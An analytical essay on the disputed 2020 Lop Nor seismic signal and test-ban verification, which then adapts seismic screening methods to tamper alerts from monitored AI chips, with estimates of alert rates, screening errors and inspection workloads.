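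The 500-tonne figure can cause the same confusion. Floyd's first statement gives 500 tonnes as the yield the IMS can detect, and the second gives it as the yield the IMS can identify. Detection works for much smaller explosions, especially at a known test site. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who wrote that templates from past tests may let the IMS detect new explosions at the same site down to a few tons or less. Rudaw quotes Floyd in April 2026 as saying the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

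A 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 3.7 by the Nevada formula and 4.2 by the Semipalatinsk formula. The seismic waves from a magnitude 2.75 event are 9 to 30 times weaker.

### Where did the signals come from?

Location had done the most to end earlier disputes, but here the locations were in doubt. The CTBTO put one event near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and the other about 60 km away, near 41.08° N, 89.63° E. Both points are 130 to 140 km south-east of the tunnels where China used to test. Yeaw placed the source at the test site itself, and so does *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by SWP, a research institute in Berlin. NORSAR said on 19 February that nobody could locate the source precisely.

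The geometry may explain the disagreement. Seen from Makanchi, the two CTBTO positions and the tunnels lie within about three degrees of each other, so they differ almost entirely in their distance from the station. (The angle and the distances above are calculated from the coordinates.) An array can measure direction fairly well, but distance has to be estimated from the delay between the P and S waves, which in this part of the record grows by about one second for every 10 km.

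An error of 12 seconds in that delay would therefore move the event by about 120 km. Such an error is conceivable because the two events were 12 seconds apart and their records overlap. If an analyst paired the P wave of the first event with the S wave of the second, the source would appear more than 100 km too far away, which is close to the distance between the CTBTO's positions and the test site. There is no evidence that this happened, but the CTBTO published no margins of error, and its positions neither show that the events were at the test site nor rule it out. The Kara Sea event of 1997 was easier to locate because stations in Finland, Norway and Russia recorded it from several sides.

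### An explosion-like signal at one station

NORSAR found the same small signal independently. Liang reports that its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as they can be in an explosion. NORSAR added that natural earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only one station has a good record, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that he did not see strong conclusive evidence.

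That caution is reasonable, given how often single stations mislead. In experiments in the western United States, about one in ten earthquake records had an explosion-like P/S ratio. A misleading record is even harder to recognise at Lop Nor because there are no similar explosions to compare it with. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996, so even the smallest produced waves more than 100 times as large as those of 2020. Yeaw's comparison with past explosions is valid only if the P/S ratio stays the same across that difference in size.

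Yeaw also argued that the signal came from a charge fired all at once, unlike a typical mining blast. The clearest signs of a blast fired in sequence are at high frequencies, which fade over 720 km, so their absence from a weak record is little evidence against one. A single charge could also have been chemical, since the treaty allows chemical explosions and China's test site is a likely place for them. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material, though a well-contained test might release none.

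Sources also disagree about the second signal. SWP interprets the pair as an explosion in a cavity followed by the cavity's collapse, and considers the pattern unlike an earthquake or a typical mining blast. But according to a *Science* magazine excerpt in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and a collapse, or from earthquakes alone.

The American evidence does not fit the collapse theory well. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes comments the seismologist Steven Gibbons made on 25 February about the record Yeaw had published. The record was labelled as an explosion and lined up with earthquake records by its first P wave. Gibbons pointed out another signal about 10 seconds earlier, from a similar direction. If the signal Yeaw marked was the explosion, the earlier one can't have been the collapse that followed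 it. If the earlier signal was the explosion, Yeaw marked the wrong one, and the P/S ratio may mix waves from two sources. Gibbons had not published a conclusion when he made these comments.

A collapse also fits poorly with effective decoupling, which works best when the cavity walls survive the blast. A cavity that falls in within 12 seconds was probably damaged. North Korea's 2017 test was a much larger explosion without any such cavity, and the collapse that followed it came eight minutes later.

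### How large could the explosion have been?

If the event was an ordinary underground explosion, its yield was small. For a magnitude of 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes and the Nevada formula about 36 tonnes. Both formulas were fitted to much larger tests, so these estimates are rough. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP attributes a figure of 10 tons to the State Department. Lawyers, Guns & Money gives 100 tons as the administration's figure for a test without decoupling. That is hard to reconcile with the measured magnitude, since such a test in hard rock should produce a magnitude of about 3.1 to 3.7.

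The true yield could be much larger if the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a large cavity. In an ordinary test, the device sits in a tight space, and the explosion crushes and cracks the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls, so the pressure on them is lower. If the pressure is low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, much less of the energy turns into seismic waves.

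The effect depends on the cavity and the rock. The American Sterling test of 1966 used a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Liang cites the National Academies, which give a factor of 70 as the largest measured reduction in apparent yield in a salt dome and estimate a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov reports a factor of only about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. The table shows the two published estimates multiplied by these factors.

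| Setting | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if the apparent yield was 3–15 t | True yield if it was 10 t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cavity | None | 3–15 t | 10 t |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5–10 | 15–150 t | 50–100 t |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 t | 200–400 t |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 t | 700 t |

The same weak signal is therefore compatible with a yield anywhere from a few tonnes to about a kiloton. Sources disagree about which row applies to Lop Nor. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies at a salt lake. Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock. Decoupling depends on the rock at the depth of the explosion, and a salty surface is weak evidence of salt at that depth, so the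 factor for hard rock seems the better guess for the tunnels.

SWP uses the decoupled yield of 200 to 400 tons as evidence that the event was nuclear, arguing that this would be too much for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. But the argument is circular, because that yield assumes the explosion was decoupled to hide it, which nobody has shown. Without decoupling, the yield would be about 10 tons, and a chemical explosion of that size is quite possible.

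Digging a large enough cavity would also be a considerable engineering project. The pressure on the walls depends on energy divided by volume, so the volume must grow in proportion to the yield. Kitov puts the radius needed for 1 kt at about 20 metres, and Sykes, in his essay on the Russian test site, put it at 28. Scaled down to 200 to 400 tons, these figures give a radius of 12 to 21 metres and between 7,000 and 37,000 cubic metres of rock to remove. Both warn that gas may leak through cracks in hard rock.

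Seismologists have few recordings of decoupled explosions to compare with a suspicious event. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration tried to add to them by setting off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site, The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports. The Energy Department plans to use the data to check its models and improve its detection algorithms. The data may show what a muffled explosion looks like near the source, but they can't improve the 2020 record, because that signal passed through different rock to a station 720 km away.

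### Satellite images and a search for other events

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, looked for non-seismic evidence by comparing satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the event. They saw no significant change and judged the images inconclusive. The lack of change counts slightly against a test in those tunnels, but China may have prepared the site before March or used another part of it, and a small contained explosion may leave no mark on the surface.

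They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found nothing at the test site that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away at 6:38 p.m. local time. This is 10:38 UTC, so it was almost certainly the bulletin event that Kitov lists at mb 3.87. It happened 80 minutes after the disputed signals and was too far away and too strong to be the alleged test.

Activity at Lop Nor makes the accusation more plausible, but it is weak evidence about this event. Satellite images show new tunnels, shafts, roads and storage buildings there in recent years. But SWP notes that similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites, where it can serve permitted experiments. The suspicion of 1997 also started with activity at a test site, and the event turned out to have happened far from that site.

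Kitov, who had used cross-correlation to find North Korea's aftershocks, applied it to the region around Lop Nor. He chose 76 events from the bulletin as templates and searched the IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020, in an area roughly the size of France. He found 30 candidate events, 12 on each of the first two days and 6 on the third. Only one was in the bulletin.

Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and only one between midnight and 06:00. Kitov thinks this suggests that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. He gives the time of the bulletin event in UTC. If his other times are also in UTC, the busy period ran from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. in Beijing, which fits afternoon and evening blasting better than an ordinary working day. The disputed signals arrived in that period, at 5:18 p.m. Beijing time.

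Analysts have not reviewed the list as the IDC requires, so some candidates may be false. Kitov worked from the date alone and does not discuss the signals at 09:18, so his study can't identify them, but it shows how common small events are in the region. If those three days were typical, there would be about 3,600 candidates a year, and many of the genuine ones would be ordinary explosions.

It therefore matters how the American government came to single out this event. If analysts searched years of records for small signals that resembled explosions, they were bound to find some, and one of them would prove little. If they already had other evidence of a test on 22 June 2020, a matching signal on that day would be much stronger evidence. Yeaw declined to say whether there was other evidence. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a *Washington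 Post* report of 9 March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests, but outsiders can't check the basis of that belief.

### The earthquake of February 2022

Larger events are much easier to identify. On 27 February 2022 an event of mb 4.8 occurred about 25 km north-west of the test tunnels, much closer than the CTBTO's positions for the 2020 events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, by Gibbons, Esteban Chaves and Mark Fisk, identified it as an earthquake using methods that need clear records from many stations.

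They located it together with past nuclear tests at well-known positions, which reduces the location errors that nearby events share. The moment tensor showed slip on a reverse fault, with 72 percent of the source a double couple and almost no change in volume. Its depth was 20 to 25 km, and surface echoes recorded in Alaska were consistent with that depth. The direction of the fault also matched earlier earthquakes and the shape of the landscape.

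| | 22 June 2020 | 27 February 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 2.75 | 4.8 |
| Good records | One station | Stations in central Asia and Alaska |
| Position | Two estimates 60 km apart, 130–140 km from the tunnels | About 25 km from the tunnels |
| Depth | Not established | 20–25 km |
| Evidence about the source | Explosion-like P/S ratio at one station | Slip on a fault, shown by the moment tensor |
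| Outcome | Open | Earthquake |

For the 2022 event, depth alone would have been enough to rule out a test. The 2020 event's waves were about 100 times weaker, too weak to provide a usable echo or enough surface waves for a moment tensor. Reanalyzing the same records is therefore unlikely to settle the question, however good the method. Records from private or national stations closer to the source might help. SWP says that some national stations also recorded the event, but no government has published enough of their data for others to repeat the analysis.

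### Who decides, and what the treaty would allow

Even with better data, the verdict would have been up to the states, because Osugi points out that the treaty's protocol reserves the final judgement for them. The protocol also does not provide for calculating yields. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, found that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation by 17 February. In August SWP still called the evidence inconclusive but recommended that Germany take the possibility of a Chinese breach seriously, partly because Beijing had offered no convincing explanation.

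The negotiators expected such cases. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the IMS was never meant to be used alone. He said the other three parts of the verification system were for disputed claims and for explosions too small for the network to identify.

Article IV of the treaty encourages states to seek an explanation first, though a government may request an inspection straight away. It can put its question to the other state directly or go through the Executive Council, in which 51 member states would sit. A request for an inspection may rest on IMS data, on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered by its own means, or on both. The main steps have short deadlines:

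| Step | Time limit | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to a direct question from another state | 48 hours | None |
| Reply to a question from the Executive Council | 48 hours after receiving it | None |
| Explanation by the accused state after an inspection request | 72 hours | None |
| Decision on the inspection | 96 hours after the request | At least 30 of 51 in favour |
| Arrival of the inspectors | 6 days after the request | None |
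| First progress report | 25 days after approval | The inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it |
| End of the inspection | 60 days after approval | A majority can add up to 70 days |
| Drilling for samples | During the inspection | Majority in favour |

Inspectors would need to arrive quickly because they would look for aftershocks and for radioactive gases that seep up from an underground explosion, and both fade. Xenon-133 loses half its activity every five days and argon-37 every 35 days. By the time of DiNanno's speech, 2,055 days after the event, argon-37 from a test would have halved 58 times and effectively vanished. Longer-lived traces would remain underground, but finding them would require drilling in the right place.

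The uncertain location would have been an even greater problem. An inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or extend more than 50 km in any direction. The two positions the CTBTO published are 60 km apart, and the tunnels are more than 120 km from either, so no single inspection could have covered all three. The United States would have had to choose an area, and an inspection of the wrong one would have found nothing and seemed to clear China.

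Washington would also have needed 30 council members to vote in favour, so an abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against. With one weak record, it might have had to reveal secret intelligence to win them over. The treaty also allows the council to penalise a state whose request it finds frivolous or abusive, for instance by making it pay for the preparations. The threat of a penalty protects states from harassment but may discourage requests about small, doubtful events.

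Confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the suspicion, though Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions might have. The voluntary notices are for explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a chemical charge that produced this signal without decoupling would have been far smaller. A prompt question would have been more useful. China would have had 48 hours to say whether a mine or a laboratory had fired a charge that afternoon, while the records and the people involved were still easy to find.

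None of these procedures is available, because the treaty has not taken effect, and the United States and China are both among the states that must still ratify it. Only voluntary measures remain. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site and that China and Russia declined. According to Newsday, Yeaw said that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its own test site.

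Of these measures, closer stations would most directly address the cause of the 2020 deadlock. Two or three stations on different sides of the site, within a few hundred kilometres, could determine the position of a magnitude 2.75 event, measure its P/S ratio from several directions and perhaps find its depth. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the technology to strengthen the network exists, at a cost.

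Better seismology would not resolve the dispute over what counts as a test. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear explosion. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Experiments just above and just below that limit can release so little nuclear energy that the chemical explosive produces almost the whole signal. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on a definition and visit one another's test sites.

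## Which parts of the seismic method could be used for tamper alerts from AI chips?

AI chip monitoring has not yet had a dispute like the one over Lop Nor, because no international agreement puts tamper sensors on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for such agreements as still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Designers can therefore still decide how to treat ambiguous alerts before the first one arrives.

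### What engineers have proposed and what exists

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters at data centres and physical inspections. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as a secure on-chip counter that records how much computing the chip has done, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that chips carrying them would take another four years to become widespread.

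Existing chips have some protection. Nvidia's H100, a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip), holds secret keys fixed at manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can send a signed report on its state. But Nvidia designed these features so that customers could share cloud hardware safely, and they do not protect the chip from someone who can take it apart.

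Physical protection would need an enclosure, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip inside one with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If sensors detect an attempt to tamper with the enclosure, the system would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contrasts such tamper-responsive enclosures with tamper-evident ones, which only preserve evidence of tampering. Tamper-evident enclosures suit sites that inspectors can visit and where misuse does not have to be stopped at once. They may also be faster and simpler to build, and could use the kinds of seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Neither kind is ready, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International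 Agreements on AI*, list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open engineering problems.

American lawmakers are the closest to requiring monitoring of AI chips, but their main concern is where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the committee's version, reports that by mid-November negotiators were considering the act for the annual defence bill, and that the final text was expected in December.

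The bill would allow inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. A chip that answers a message from a known server within a few milliseconds must be near that server, because no signal travels faster than light. This method has been demonstrated on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who cosponsored the bill said Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

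The bill as introduced would also make exporters report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says location data would stay with the companies unless they had such evidence. The test-ban network sends its data to every member state, whereas under the bill each company would screen its own alerts and need a rule for deciding when evidence is credible.

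Several works on AI draw on nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the test-ban network, but its sketch of a chip agreement relies mostly on declared inventories, serial numbers, cameras and random inspections, which come from other treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and mentions hardware that would alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. In April 2026 about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students met for two days to work on the comparison between AI and nuclear arms control. One result was *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to measure the intensity of verification.

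Applying seismic screening to tamper alerts is an inference, as are the chip examples below, except those from a named source.

### Discriminants with a known physical cause

Seismologists trust the P/S ratio partly because they know why it differs between earthquakes and explosions. A discriminant for tamper alerts should also differ between benign faults and interference for a known physical reason. A pattern found only in past data might disappear when the hardware changed.

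*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects to comparisons between nuclear and AI verification because nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI systems have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for predicting what an AI model will do. It matters less for tamper alerts, because whether someone opened an enclosure is a physical question, though objective standards for answering it would still have to be developed.

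Three kinds of evidence seem promising:

- Agreement between sensors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests enclosures with several sensors that measure electrical properties such as capacitance and resistance. Opening an enclosure changes its structure and should affect several readings at once, while a worn-out sensor should affect only its own.
- Temperature and power logs. If a fan fails, the chip should warm up before the alert. If a circuit loses power, every device on it should go silent at the same moment. H100s already record their own power use, and data centres meter theirs.
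- Clustering in time and place. Benign faults with separate causes should be scattered. If 1 percent of chips raise an alert each year, independently of one another, the chance that a second chip in a rack of 70 does so within an hour of the first is about one in 13,000. Several alerts in one rack within an hour therefore almost certainly have a common cause.

Alerts that occur together could share a cause such as a cooling failure or a person opening the rack, so their timing narrows the possibilities but doesn't show whether someone tampered with the chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, explains that chips training a model together are so tightly synchronised that one failure can stop the whole job. If many chips go quiet because one failed, an inspector should count this as one event.

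Nobody yet knows the error rates of these discriminants. Ansari found no published study that measured false positives even for the simpler task of using power data to detect that a data centre is training an AI model.

### A reference population of known faults

To interpret an alert, a monitor needs records of past faults with known causes. Data centre operators have collected many. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites an analysis of 11 months of records from two clusters, covering more than 150 million GPU-hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from a system with three types of Nvidia GPU. The memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, and the least reliable component was a small processor that manages the GPU.

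Such records help most with alerts that resemble ordinary faults, such as a chip that stops transmitting. When a server loses contact with one of its chips, engineers call it a GPU dropout, and Nvidia's chips have an error code for it. In *From Detection to Recovery*, dropouts made up 2 percent of all faults in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs run by the Chinese company ByteDance, and 11.8 percent in the 504-GPU cluster. The second figure comes from two of about 17 faults, so it may be due to chance. A small operator's own history would therefore be a poor reference, which is a reason for operators to pool their records.

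The existing records come from chips without tamper sensors, so they contain faults but no false tamper alerts. They also contain no known cases of tampering, just as Novaya Zemlya had no well-recorded small explosions.

A pilot project could fill the first gap. If 10,000 chips in sensor-equipped enclosures raised benign alerts at a rate of 1 percent a year, engineers could open about 100 enclosures a year and determine the cause of each alert. Staged interference could fill the second gap, much as announced chemical explosions would have helped at Novaya Zemlya. Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which experts attack a system to test it. Engineers also already inject faults with known causes into clusters to test how well they recover.

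To be 95 percent confident that a screen wrongly clears fewer than 2 percent of tampered chips, testers would need to stage 149 independent tampering cases without a single wrong clearance.

### Corrections for site and hardware generation

A seismologist corrects the P/S ratio for the distance and path of the waves before comparing it with past events. In the same way, a monitor should compare the number of alerts at a data centre with the number expected there:

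R = log₁₀(A/E), with E = N × t × g × s

A is the observed number of alerts and E is the expected number. N is the number of chips and t is the time in years. The yearly rate of benign alerts for that generation of hardware is g, and s is a site factor, which is 1 for an average site. An R near zero is normal.

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 20 alerts in a month. At an assumed rate of 1 percent a year and with s equal to 1, the expected number of alerts is 8.3, so R is 0.38. If the expected rate were exactly right and the alerts were independent, 20 or more alerts in a month would happen by chance about once in 2,400 months. Such a month therefore looks like strong evidence that something is wrong.

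The expected rate is probably not that precise. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a finding that failure rates varied by a factor of seven in a cluster of 16,000 A100s, an older type of GPU. If benign alerts varied as much, the normal number for this site could be from about 3 to 22 a month, and 20 alerts would be unremarkable. This variation corresponds to model error in seismology. It affects all the chips at a site together, so having more chips doesn't average it out.

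Hardware generation matters for the same reason. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* predicts that newer systems will fail more often than the older ones we have figures for, because they have more memory and cables. A monitor who applied the old rates would find sites with new hardware suspicious.

A newly released chip has no fault history, like a region with no recorded earthquakes. A monitor could do what Fisk and colleagues did for such regions and use the overall average with a larger uncertainty, but would have to accept more inspections of new chips in their first year or two.

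### Four categories instead of two

The test-ban screening puts each event in one of four categories. A chip monitor could use similar ones:

| Category | Meaning for a tamper alert | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not considered | Below an agreed severity | The monitor counts it, in case the site's rate rises |
| Insufficient data | The measurements needed to judge it are missing | The operator must supply them by a deadline |
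| Cleared | At least one measurement is inconsistent with interference by an agreed margin | It stays on file |
| Not cleared | The measurements fit interference or are too uncertain to rule it out | Inspection |

As in seismic screening, the starting hypothesis is the serious one, and the data have to contradict it before the monitor clears an alert.

The "insufficient data" category is especially important because a missing log could otherwise pass for a normal one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a comparable category. Baker reports that for 2021 the agency neither cleared nor accused 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection rules, and listed its evaluation of possible undeclared nuclear material and activities in them as still "ongoing."

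A chip monitor should improve on the seismic version by distinguishing a sensor that was out of service from one that was working but recorded nothing. Chip monitors also have the advantage of being able to ask the operator for the missing records. If the operator didn't answer by the deadline, the alert would move to "not cleared".

These categories are possible only if the hardware leaves time to judge each alert. An enclosure that destroys the chip when a sensor triggers responds to every alert as if it were a proven breach. If 1 percent of the chips in a fleet of 100,000 had a benign alert each year, such enclosures would destroy about 1,000 chips a year by mistake. Even wiping only the keys would leave these chips unable to sign reports. A tamper-evident enclosure would suit this kind of screening better, unless a single altered chip were very dangerous.

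Reporting four categories would reveal little about the operator's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests might output only yes or no to protect confidential information, and four categories would need two bits instead of one.

Baker and colleagues also describe how a monitor can respond when findings remain ambiguous. It can ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation of the site, then make more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demand that computing clusters be turned off while the investigation continues. Another option is a partial penalty to deter a state from accumulating many ambiguous violations. A question and an inspection seem proportionate for a single uncleared alert. Turning off a cluster would be very expensive and would make sense only if other evidence pointed to a serious breach.

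### Notice of maintenance and relocation

Technicians often open AI servers. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM's AI clusters had failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many faults needed vendor repair. If this rate applied to individual chips, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 2,000 to 5,000 failures a month. Any repair that involved opening an enclosure would trigger its tamper sensors.

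Operators could therefore announce such work in advance, as the test-ban system asks states to do for large chemical explosions. A notice would list the serial numbers of the chips, the time and the planned work. As with blasts, it would be more convincing than a later explanation. The monitor could then compare the notice with what the sensors reported:

| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
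| Chip listed in the notice | Expected | The work may not have taken place, or the sensor may be faulty |
| Chip not listed | Goes to screening | Normal |

If a chip was listed in advance for repair but its sensor stayed silent, the monitor would learn that the sensor may have missed the work. The monitor could not learn this from an unannounced repair. Announced routine maintenance would therefore test the sensors at no extra cost.

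Baker's sketch of an agreement includes a form of notice for moving chips. States would report the location and serial number of every advanced AI chip and update the reports regularly. Data centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Sites might also have to keep chips for a minimum period after arrival so that inspectors could check them. If a chip stopped transmitting during an announced move and responded from its declared destination within the time limit, the move would explain the interruption.

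Unlike test-ban notices, which are voluntary, notices for chips should be mandatory. An unannounced opening would then break the rules, even if the reason was innocent. To allow for urgent repairs, the rules could let operators send a notice just before the work starts, as long as the monitor receives it before the alert.

Technicians could do more than a notice describes, so inspectors would have to watch some of the announced work, and the operator should not know long in advance which. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because it requires "periodic" audits but not random or short-notice ones. Baker also recommends inspections at random times and short notice.

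### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how screening would work:

- There are 100,000 monitored chips.
- Each year, 1 percent of them raise a benign alert.
- A screen clears 80 percent of the benign alerts.
- It also wrongly clears 2 percent of the tampered chips that raise an alert.

The 1 percent alert rate is the least certain input. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 17,500 a year. An alert rate of 1 percent would produce 1,000 alerts a year, which would mean that about one failure in 18 triggers a tamper sensor. Nobody has tested this, since no large fleet has tamper-detecting enclosures.

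With these inputs there are 1,000 benign alerts a year. The screen clears 800 and leaves 200 for inspection, about four a week. If 50 tampered chips also raised alerts, the screen would wrongly clear one of them on average. Inspectors would then have 249 alerts to check, about one in five of them real. With five tampered chips, only about one in 42 would be real, and with none, all 200 inspections would find a harmless cause. As in the seismic case, an alert that isn't cleared would therefore justify an inspection but not an accusation.

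If every hardware failure triggered an alert, there would be 17,500 benign alerts, and the same screen would leave 3,500 of them. The workload thus depends as much on the rate of benign alerts as on the quality of the screen, and better-designed enclosures might reduce it more cheaply than better statistics.

If the monitor adds a second screen with the same error rates but based on different measurements, the result depends on how the two are combined. Under the test-ban system's rule, either screen could clear an alert. A more cautious rule would require both to clear it.

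It also depends on whether the screens make their mistakes independently. They may not if, for example, both use the same temperature log or were calibrated on the same unrepresentative faults. In the table, "half shared" means the second screen repeats the first one's answer in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest.

| Rule | Errors | Benign alerts left for inspection | Tampered chips wrongly cleared |
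| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One screen | – | 200 | 2% |
| Either screen can clear | Independent | 40 | 3.96% |
| Either screen can clear | Half shared | 120 | 2.98% |
| Either screen can clear | Fully shared | 200 | 2% |
| Both screens must clear | Independent | 360 | 0.04% |
| Both screens must clear | Half shared | 280 | 1.02% |
| Both screens must clear | Fully shared | 200 | 2% |

If either screen can clear an alert, adding a second screen whose errors are independent of the first's cuts inspections by 80 percent but almost doubles the share of tampered chips that get through. If both must clear it, inspections rise by 80 percent, and only one tampered chip in 2,500 gets through. If the two screens always make the same errors, the second changes nothing under either rule.

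Wrongly assuming independence would be a worse mistake with the cautious rule. The calculated miss rate would be 0.04 percent, but if half of the answers were shared, the real rate would be about 25 times as high. Testing could reveal this in principle, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.04 percent would take about 7,500 staged cases without a miss, which is hardly practical. The monitor could instead test how often both screens fail on the same staged case.

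Errors can also be shared between chips. Suppose someone alters 50 chips in the same way, all of them raise an alert, and the screen has a 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing each one. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly clear about one chip, and the chance that it clears all 50 is practically zero. If its errors depend on the method of interference, it will clear either all 50 or none, with a 2 percent chance of clearing all. The average number of wrongly cleared chips is one in both cases, so the average does not show whether errors are shared. For the same reason, 149 staged cases that all used one method would count as little more than a single test.

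### Inspecting what remains

The 200 remaining alerts are too many for separate visits. Baker notes that US–Russian arms treaties allowed each side 10 to 28 inspections a year. If the 100,000 chips were spread evenly over ten data centres, each would have 20 uncleared alerts a year, and inspectors could cover them all by visiting each centre twice, for a total of 20 inspections. Waiting for the next visit would matter less than in a test-ban inspection, where the radioactive gases decay. A tamper-evident seal would still show the damage months later if the operator had to leave the chip as it was.

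Other researchers also favour cheap checks followed by a few expensive ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared methods for verifying where chips are and concluded that the most effective would probably be signals from the chips, supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive, and best reserved for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less, but an operator could stage or manipulate them. Baker compares starting with cheap checks to testing pooled samples for a disease before testing individuals, and thinks that fewer false alarms would probably help states take the remaining alarms seriously.

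Screening can't help with tampered chips that never raise an alert. For these Baker proposes that inspectors pick chips at random from the declared list, and that the operator give them access. The chance of finding at least one tampered chip in a sample of n is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of tampered chips, assuming that an inspector recognises a tampered chip when examining it. If 1 percent of the 100,000 chips were tampered with, a sample of 300 would find at least one with a probability of 95 percent. If only 50 were, the same sample would have a 14 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent would take about 6,000 inspections. Random checks would therefore reveal interference on a large scale, while finding a few dozen altered chips would depend mostly on the alerts.

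## Where does the comparison between seismic events and chip faults break down?

Earthquakes involve no deception, and a tester who wants to disguise an explosion cannot control the rock between it and the seismic stations. The owner of a monitored chip, however, controls its room, power and cooling, and can use all of these to mislead an inspector. Other differences also weaken the comparison, but some of them make the chip monitor's job easier.

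### Staging an innocent cause

Seismologists have studied ways to cheat since the idea of decoupling appeared in 1959. Most of these schemes weaken the signal or hide it in another one. One instead tries to make the signal look like an earthquake's. The tester fires several explosions over a few seconds, so that the first sets the P-wave magnitude (mb) while all of them add to the surface waves. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment dismissed this scheme in 1988. It works only if analysts measure the P wave over a single cycle, and only at certain distances, so it would fail against a well-distributed network. The National Research Council adds that it fails against modern digital records, which cover a broad range of periods.

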